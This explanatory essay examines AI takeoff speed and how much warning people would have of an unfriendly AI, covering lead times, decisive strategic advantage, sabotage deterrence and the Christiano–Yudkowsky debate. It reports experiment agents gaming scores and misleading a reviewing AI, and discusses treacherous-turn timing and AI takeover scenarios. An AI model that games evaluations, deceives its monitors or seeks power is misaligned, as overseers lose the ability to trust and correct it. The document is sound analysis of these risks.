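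People can do some of this work in advance. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could help with some of the problems an intelligence explosion brings, but that others will arrive before it does, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the explosion starts. A company could also decide beforehand which signs would make it stop training a model. If preparation cut the response time in the worked example from six months to three, people could cope with progress at 16 times the ordinary pace instead of eight.

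They could also slow progress down. The restrictions Ord mentions include limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at particular levels. If progress ran at 50 times the ordinary pace, a six-month pause between the two levels would raise the warning time from one month to about seven. The pause would add the full six months only if it bound every project that could reach the second level and began before the AI could evade it.

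### Using AI to respond faster

If AI sped up progress and people's response to it by the same factor, people would be no worse off in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. For example, they might have a fiftieth of the usual warning but need only a fiftieth of the usual time to respond.

That seems unlikely for the whole response, because parts of it involve people persuading one another. Suppose that two of the six months are spent on technical work and four on reaching agreement and acting. At ten times the ordinary pace, AI cuts the technical work to about six days, so the response takes 4.2 months, within the 4.8 months of warning. At 50 times the pace, the technical work takes about a day, but reaching agreement and acting still takes four months, and there is only one month of warning.

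Researchers have begun to measure how far AI can speed up the technical part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, which employs one of the three researchers and hosts another in its fellowship.

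For each fault, four agents surveyed earlier research, then five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their findings and tried again. They couldn't see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers kept one more test completely hidden from them.

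Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If the untrained model scored 60 out of 100 and the trained one 80, the method had closed half the gap. They combined three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero for that fault. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

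For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced bad behaviour in nearly all conditions of a separate audit, in which an AI tried to provoke it over one or more turns of conversation.

The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

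In a takeoff, people might have to use an existing AI to align a stronger successor, and one experiment came closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, at 158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The early version had also already received some training on alignment data.

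These results are good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known faults, but much weaker evidence about detection, since people had already identified all ten faults and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is new or too rare to have a test. Harder faults might appear only when an AI works independently for days, which would make every experiment slow. The researchers therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

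A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheats just resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight attempts involved misleading the AI that reviewed the proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from an attempt in which they had caught cheating. They note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The count also excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

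*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that even AI agents with no wish to sabotage alignment research could produce false confidence. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. The plan depends on each generation being only a little more capable than the last, so that the existing AI can handle the new problems. Large jumps in capability between models would therefore weaken the plan.

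Researchers cannot measure the safety of a powerful AI directly by putting it where it could cause a catastrophe and watching. They have to decide what indirect tests imply, and their judgement may be systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train agents to win the approval of human reviewers, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test.

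Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. If five independent reviewers each miss a flaw one time in five, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they all miss it one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will treat related evidence as independent and conclude that a dangerous AI is safe.

AI will probably shorten the time needed to respond, but by less than it speeds up progress, because the hardest parts of detection lack the quick and reliable feedback that capability research usually has. AI's help could still be decisive at moderate speeds, as in the example at ten times the ordinary pace.

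### How a slow takeoff can be worse

In Bostrom's story, years of gradual progress make the researchers more confident but no better informed about the AI's aims. A slow takeoff gives people more real evidence, but also more time to get used to AI and dismiss anyone who warns about it. Businesses and governments may come to depend on systems they would later need to switch off. If AI also causes mass unemployment, governments could be dealing with unrest just when they need to respond to an unfriendly AI.

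A sudden danger can be easier to take seriously than a gradual one. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The test was a single step with an obvious point to stop and check. In a slow takeoff, each model is only slightly more capable than one that seemed safe, so developers may approve it without much thought. Fifty such steps, each with an independent 1 percent risk of disaster, carry a combined risk of about 40 percent.

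More time also lets dangerous systems spread. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a gradual takeoff as muddled and hard to control because it goes through the usual channels, where few actors have much influence over the whole. Suppose a hard takeoff happens in one project with a 30 percent chance of producing an unfriendly AI that nobody can stop, while a soft takeoff involves twenty projects that are more careful, each with a 2 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty produces such an AI is 33 percent.

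Yudkowsky compared this situation to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. In his view, making most AIs friendly is enough only if a single unfriendly one can't cause a global catastrophe. Friendly AIs might be able to contain an unfriendly one, but that depends on their relative power. Also, an AI that never harms people itself won't necessarily stop others from building one that does.

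## When an AI or its owner could stop rival projects

Warning time runs out, at the latest, when an unfriendly AI gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages big enough to let it take control of the world. A company or government could also have such an advantage through an AI that obeys it.

An unfriendly AI in this position could keep people from switching it off or building anything strong enough to oppose it. A friendly one could stop every rival project, including any that would have produced an unfriendly AI. An AI that obeys its owner could do the same, but everyone else would then depend on what the owner wanted. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) suggests that a project with an aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects instead of taking over the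 world.

The lead an AI or its owner would need to stop rival projects depends on the technology everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the ruler might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

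A project with the advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. In 1946, the United States instead offered to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted. Bostrom lists reasons people might hold back, such as the losses a war would bring, doubts about the outcome, and fear that some members of their own group would turn on the rest. He thinks these concerns would restrain a superintelligent AI much less, so an unfriendly AI that could take over probably would.

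### The gap between leader and follower

To judge whether one project could get so far ahead, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the gap between the leader and its nearest follower. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If it lasts decades, several projects probably go through it together. He estimated the gaps for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important:

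| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

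Every gap between leader and follower is longer than a takeoff of hours or days and shorter than a takeoff of several decades. In many of these races, spies and public information helped the follower. Ideas that need no new factories can be easier to hide. For example, academics discovered two of the main methods of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

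Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, the leader starts six months before its rival. Each project takes nine months to reach crossover, when most of the AI's improvement starts to come from its own work, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence at month 12, three months before its rival reaches crossover.

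Followers usually gain by imitating the leader, which tends to close the gap. But Bostrom warns that imitation could stop helping them once the gap is large. The leader may have moved to methods that its rivals can't use, and an AI's parts, unlike a company's employees, won't take its secrets to a competitor.

### A four-month lead

Suppose one project is four months ahead of its only rival and enters takeoff first. When the rival enters takeoff four months later, the leader is ahead by four months of ordinary progress if its pace hasn't changed, 12 months if its pace has tripled, and 40 months if its pace has increased tenfold.

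These figures assume that the leader keeps up the same pace for all four months and that nobody interferes with it. They also assume that the rival continues at the ordinary pace, without benefiting from the leader's AI or speeding up by other means. The assumption about the rival matters most, as the next table shows.

| Leader's pace | Lead if the rival stays at the ordinary pace | Lead if the rival doubles its pace | Lead if the rival matches the leader |
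|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 20 months | 4 months |

*The leads are in months of ordinary progress, at the moment the rival reaches the leader's starting point.*

If both projects run at ten times the ordinary pace, a rival that was four months behind reaches the leader's current position in about 12 days. A fast takeoff increases the lead only to the extent that the rival doesn't get the same speedup.

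Even a 40-month lead might not be decisive. The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted 49 months, and the United States never managed to dominate the Soviet Union with it. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* nevertheless guesses that a four-year lead in such weapons would be decisive and a two-year lead would not. American bombs at the time were small by later standards, and there were few of them at first. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on this subject, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. He doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it.

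A lead in AI could matter more than an equally long lead in nuclear weapons if the AI then improves every other technology. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that a country can fall behind in one or two military technologies and keep the balance of power, but that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. This is plausible for superintelligence but much less certain for an AI that has only begun its takeoff, even if no rival has anything as good.

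### Kokotajlo's case for a single winner in a soft takeoff

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff, though many people who expect a soft takeoff also expect that no project will pull decisively ahead. He accepted Christiano's picture of a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and still put the chance of such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

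Kokotajlo starts by comparing the military power of past countries on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 percent of the time. He thinks Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points above the entire world of around 1910. He also notes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that later ships soon made those steamships obsolete. He thinks any great power of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't stood in its way.

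Kokotajlo concludes that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world at several points since the Industrial Revolution began. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead gives the same advantage, and if it runs a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months is enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo then has to explain why nobody built a 30-year lead in the past. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. He argues that a single AI project leaks less than a whole economy and has to keep its secrets for only a few years. He doesn't expect leaks to become ten to a hundred times more frequent just because research speeds up that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to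 build its bomb.

The leading companies would therefore "go quiet", using everyone's public research while keeping their own secret. If the other projects formed a coalition to keep up, it would have to stop its many members from leaking to the leader. Kokotajlo adds that a coalition that managed this would in effect be one more project and could gain the advantage itself.

The historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Germany in 1939 never faced a world with the technology of 1910. When a new type of warship appeared, other powers with suitable shipyards could build it too, and the arms race began again. Kokotajlo also miscalculates in his main scenario. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to reach his threshold of 30 years, progress would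 have to be 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

### Christiano's reply and Kokotajlo's correction

Christiano replied that the rest of the world speeds up too. A project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than competitors that sell theirs, so it has less to spend on computers and research. In an economy growing that fast, it would soon fall behind unless it was already a large part of the world economy. He had made a similar point in 2014, in the discussion of Grace's guide. If a team with a budget of a billion dollars became a thousand times more productive, it would produce as much as a trillion dollars would ordinarily buy, which is still less than the world spends on its militaries.

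Christiano saw an exception if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then end up with 90 percent. He thought this was unlikely, and that people could make it even less likely by communicating clearly about what was coming.

A company could also earn money and keep its lead by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could instead fund one secret project by taxing the whole growing economy. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about companies.

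Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a different mistake in his argument, confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 36 secret ideas and everyone finds one idea a month, its rivals need three years to catch up. If everyone starts finding ten ideas a month, they need less than four months.

He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public research helps both projects, the gap in time shrinks dramatically. A leader that finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself can hardly keep a three-year lead through a soft takeoff. Kokotajlo calls his original argument "wrong" for this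 reason, but he still believes that a short lead could be decisive during rapid progress and that such leads are common.

Whether one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on how widely companies share the research. Kokotajlo thinks a corporation that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. He pictures it gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than defeating it in a war. Usually, its own AIs would have taken over the corporation first.

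A soft takeoff therefore makes a single winner less likely, but still possible. The outcome depends largely on whether every company can use the AI that speeds up research, or only the company that built it.

### Catastrophe without domination

People can run out of time before any AI is able to rule the world. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI that destroyed both civilization and itself would have had a major strategic advantage without ever having a decisive one in Bostrom's sense.

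An AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to stop rival projects. Sotala argues that it could be dangerous if it were good enough at one crucial thing, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. How good it would need to be depends on the world's defences. It also might not have to escape, because its owners could release it for profit or because they were confident it was safe. Even if it stayed officially confined, it might effectively run a company through its advice, if that advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

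In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI waits until it is strong enough to succeed. Sotala points out that competition could make waiting a bad choice. Suppose an AI would have a 10 percent chance of taking over if it acted today and a 60 percent chance if it prepared for another year. If there is a 90 percent chance that another AI will act first and ruin its plans, waiting gives it only a 6 percent chance of success, so it does better by acting now, even though it will probably fail. Its first move might also be more modest, such as gaining enough independence to defend itself against stronger AIs.

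A hard takeoff inside one project makes a decisive advantage more likely, because nobody else has time to catch up. A soft takeoff with many unfriendly AIs gives each of them a reason to act early. Some of those attempts would be warnings that people could learn from. Others might kill millions of people, and Sotala adds that the resulting disorder could leave institutions less able to deal with the next AI.

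### Theft and physical production

A rival doesn't have to repeat the leader's research if it can steal the finished AI. In the example, the leader is 40 months of ordinary progress ahead and is advancing at ten times the ordinary pace. If the rival steals a copy of a model the leader finished two weeks ago, it is then only about five months of ordinary progress behind. Kokotajlo's argument that leaks won't become much more frequent is less reassuring here, because one successful theft could be enough. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that security experts at major AI companies think the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated those companies already.

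The thief would also need enough chips to run the model and people who could keep improving it. In a very fast takeoff, the stolen model might be out of date before the thief learned to run and improve it. If the model is unfriendly, stealing it stops the original owner from dominating everyone else but doesn't make the world safer, because two projects now have an unfriendly AI instead of one.

Physical production is a more serious obstacle for the leader. An AI that is years ahead in software still has to affect the world through machines, weapons or people. Factories take time to build, and rivals may own most of the existing ones. Christiano argued in 2014 that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force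 than to take everyone else's.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual counterexample. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one participant noted that Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with only a few hundred men of their own. Others replied that disease had killed many of the defenders and that many local people had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have local help too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge when the war was over.

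An AI with persuasive ability and willing allies might need few machines of its own at first. But each ally could notice what it was doing, and recruiting them would take time even if the AI thought very quickly. The need for physical production probably gives people more time to respond, but how much more depends on what the AI can get others to do for it.

### Nuclear deterrence

Because a country that falls behind in AI might still have nuclear weapons, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its opponents in most ways but still has to fear nuclear retaliation. A "strategic monopoly" removes that fear and gives the state complete power over its rivals. Only a strategic monopoly clearly fits Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage.

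To get from the first level to the second, the leader would need a dependable way to find an opponent's nuclear weapons, stop them in flight or otherwise keep the opponent from using them. AI might eventually make this possible. But no one could safely test such a system against a real arsenal, and the leader would risk losing whole cities if the system was even slightly unreliable. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a short software lead would let one government dominate the others.

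Deterrence works less well against an unfriendly AI than against a government. Nuclear threats deter governments because they don't want to lose their cities. An AI might not care about cities, and it might run on computers in several countries, including the country making the threat. Sotala also pointed out that an AI that expects people to destroy it might see war as its best chance of survival, even if it expects to lose.

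### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals could also try to stop the leader before its advantage became decisive. Bostrom expected powerful governments to take over promising projects at home and perhaps to destroy foreign ones that they couldn't acquire. Hendrycks and colleagues turn this into a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

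States would have reason to act because a rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control of it, which could threaten everyone else's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers. They recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

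MAIM is unusually useful for catching an unfriendly AI because the rival doesn't need to know anything about the AI's aims. A sign that a takeoff is starting is reason enough to act. Hiding its intentions perfectly wouldn't protect an AI from a foreign government that disabled its data centre just because the AI was too capable.

But the rival has to notice the takeoff in time. In the example, a leader working at ten times the ordinary pace makes 30 months of ordinary progress in the first three months. If a foreign intelligence service needs those three months to recognize the takeoff and its government needs another month to decide how to respond, the leader will have made 40 months of ordinary progress before anyone acts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a stable standoff requires each side to have enough insight into the other's projects and the ability to sabotage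 them. A hard takeoff inside one secret project could deprive rivals of that insight, and the leader's AI might improve its defences enough to prevent sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals would have only the threat of missile strikes left, which would be dangerously unstable. A government might then strike early because it expected to lose the option later. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines that the United States is about to reach superintelligence three months before China. China might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as attacking American data centres. So if both sides expected a hard takeoff, a lead too short to be decisive at the ordinary pace of progress could still start a war.

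Fear of sabotage could also give outsiders less warning of an unfriendly AI. A company or government that expected an attack would have good reason to hide its progress, move its computers and tell fewer people about its results. Outsiders can monitor a project best when it is visible, but visibility also makes it easier to sabotage.

An agreement to slow down would avoid some of these risks. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. The plan would delay research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries, so that superintelligence arrived over many years, "maybe a decade or so". Spreading power makes it harder for one project to dominate the rest, but it also creates more projects that could produce an unfriendly AI. The plan therefore also depends on delay and transparency.

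### How close the leading developers are

The four-month lead in the example is close to a real gap. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models overall. Epoch also counts how often a different company takes the lead. If having the best model already let a company steadily widen its lead, this would happen rarely, so frequent changes are some evidence that no company can do this yet.

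Neither figure measures how long a lead would last in a takeoff. The four-month lag describes followers that can use the leader's products, read published research and hire from the same pool of people. They might take much longer to match a leader that had stopped sharing anything. The lag also compares open models with the best models overall, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two leading companies or between the United States and China. The count of changes in the lead covers the top companies but doesn't measure the size of each lead. The lead could change five times in a year while the companies stayed almost level.

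Both figures also leave out much of what would make a lead decisive, such as how many chips each company controls, how much its AI speeds up its own research, and whether a government would back it with military force. They depend on models that outsiders can test, so they could be most misleading if the leading companies kept their best models for their own research, as Kokotajlo expects. A company that did this would seem to be making no progress, and its competitors might even appear to overtake it while its lead was growing.

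## The case for a gradual takeoff, 2018 to 2022

Christiano doubted that a company could pull decisively ahead in secret, partly because he expected AI to transform the economy well before anyone built a superintelligence. He made the general case in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), an essay that revived the position Hanson had defended against Yudkowsky ten years earlier.

### A test based on world output

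Christiano wanted a definition of slow takeoff that people could check. He predicted that world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows about 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano also predicted a doubling within eight years (about 9 percent a year) before one within two years (about 41 percent).

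If output grows by 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent in successive years and then by 100 percent, the takeoff is slow, because output more than doubles in the four years before it doubles in a single year. If growth is instead 3, 3, 5 and 10 percent and then 100 percent, the takeoff is fast, because output rises by only 23 percent in the four years beforehand.

A takeoff can pass this test and still be alarming. Output could double in four years and again in the fifth, so the world might go from ordinary growth to 100 percent a year in about five years.

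Christiano also argued that AI has larger effects sooner in a "slow" takeoff. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, the world economy might already be growing at 20 or 30 percent a year in the late 2030s in a slow takeoff, but would still look ordinary ahead of a fast one. In a September 2021 commentary on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. Both can be right, because Christiano counts back from superintelligence rather than forward from today. His comparison is more useful here because the years just before superintelligence are the ones that matter for warning time.

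### Why weaker systems would come first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If so, AI would never go straight from unimportant to overwhelming.

Profit gives people a reason to build weaker AI first. Christiano argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could only transform it, because that investor would have made enormous profits in those six months.

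He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Suppose AI contributes 1 percent as much to AI research as people do, and its contribution doubles every year. It matches the human contribution after about six and a half years, and the pace of progress is then only twice what people would manage alone. The pace might then double again in six months, and again in three.

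In an online debate with Yudkowsky after the commentary, Christiano guessed that AI at this crossing point would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. He saw no reason why AI should overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, because a version that improved more slowly would have overtaken them first. Likewise, if one system could reach superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier system would be the one to take off.

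This is a strong argument if ability rises smoothly with effort, because a takeoff then starts with the weakest system that can sustain one. The argument also depends on people using AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to do that for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, and then one day became willing. A ban on using AI to do AI research could therefore make a takeoff sharper if someone later lifted or broke the ban.

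Yudkowsky thought the argument ignored thresholds like the one in Fermi's nuclear pile. He accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one, but thought the gap might be only a month, or an hour. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander doubts that the comparison with a pile helps, because an AI's improvements don't die out the way neutrons do.

### Jumps in past technologies

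Christiano's argument would be more convincing if past technologies had usually improved in small steps. He thought they had, and considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception. The research group AI Impacts looked for other exceptions in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept expanding until 2020.

The researchers started with inventions that seemed sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one they chose measures with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They calculated the size of each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate, minus the years that had passed since the previous figure.

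AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out from it. They found 88 jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

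| Event | Measure | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
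| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

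Some of these jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and nobody seems to have built a larger one for four decades. Its jump also shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13 if one assumes that the accelerating growth in the size of warships would have continued.

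Transatlantic flight is a better guide to how a jump could happen in AI. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but for years none could fly the approximately 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean. When one could, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, because aeroplanes had gained speed during the years when they lacked the range. Similarly, an AI might improve steadily at most of a researcher's skills and still be unable to replace the researcher until it acquired the last one.

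Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile's jump by comparing the trends for rockets and aircraft. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to get across had to be far faster than any aircraft. But nobody knows which skills an AI system must have before its other skills matter.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that progress could jump once AI can replace a human worker. It replies that people rarely have to replace a worker all at once. They can use a partly capable system alongside the worker, so its strengths take effect gradually. Another argument is that developers could copy the first human-level AI cheaply and run huge numbers of them. AI Impacts responds that audio players can also be copied cheaply in large numbers, but a new one only replaces one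 that was slightly worse. It also argues that feedback loops like recursive self-improvement are common and very rarely become strong enough to dominate the world, though it would change its view given good reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop.

AI Impacts concludes that large jumps are very rare in technology. It has seen no argument that makes one much more likely in AI, but it considers that question open. Of the 38 trends it studied, 12 contained a large robust jump, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so this share is a loose upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a stricter check would confirm a third of these, which would leave 8 percent of the technologies.

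These counts are decent evidence against a jump equal to a century of progress, but much weaker evidence that people would have time to catch an unfriendly AI, because a much smaller jump could eliminate the warning period. AI Impacts mentions that chess programs gained a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007, which is too little to count as a jump in its study. In the earlier example, AI improving at the ordinary pace takes four years to get from its first signs of unfriendliness to being unstoppable, so a five-year gain could carry it past both levels at once.

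### The debate over chimpanzees and AlphaGo

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that its effect would be nearly as large. His main example was human evolution. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment.

Christiano had already argued in his essay that natural selection had not favored chimpanzees that were good at science or technology, so a small change could make an enormous difference to those abilities. AI developers, however, want useful systems and will take the easy gains early. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap, but only because it had overlooked something obvious for years.

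Yudkowsky granted that progress might look different when people are deliberately trying to build general intelligence. But early humans evolved brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and much the same brains could later build nuclear power plants. Natural selection had produced these abilities without adding many genes. He concluded that some small changes to a mind open up many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change.

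Human evolution shows that a jump of this kind is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will make one, because it is a single case and people disagree about what caused the jump. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe much of their success to language and sharing inventions rather than to vastly superior individual minds.

It is also hard to say how fast human evolution was by the standards of AI research. The Astral Codex Ten essay notes that about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared separate chimpanzees from humans. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s, is about one year. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, assuming a chimpanzee-level AI couldn't double world output. The essay calls the comparison very forced.

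The two men also exchanged examples from technology. Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first fission weapons, and two programs from the AI company DeepMind: AlphaGo, which played the board game Go far better than earlier programs, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. He asked where one could find a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions.

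Christiano thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory put money into a problem that mostly individual programmers had worked on. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time it could take over AI research, and he thought nobody could easily make a giant gain in such a crowded field. He admitted he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

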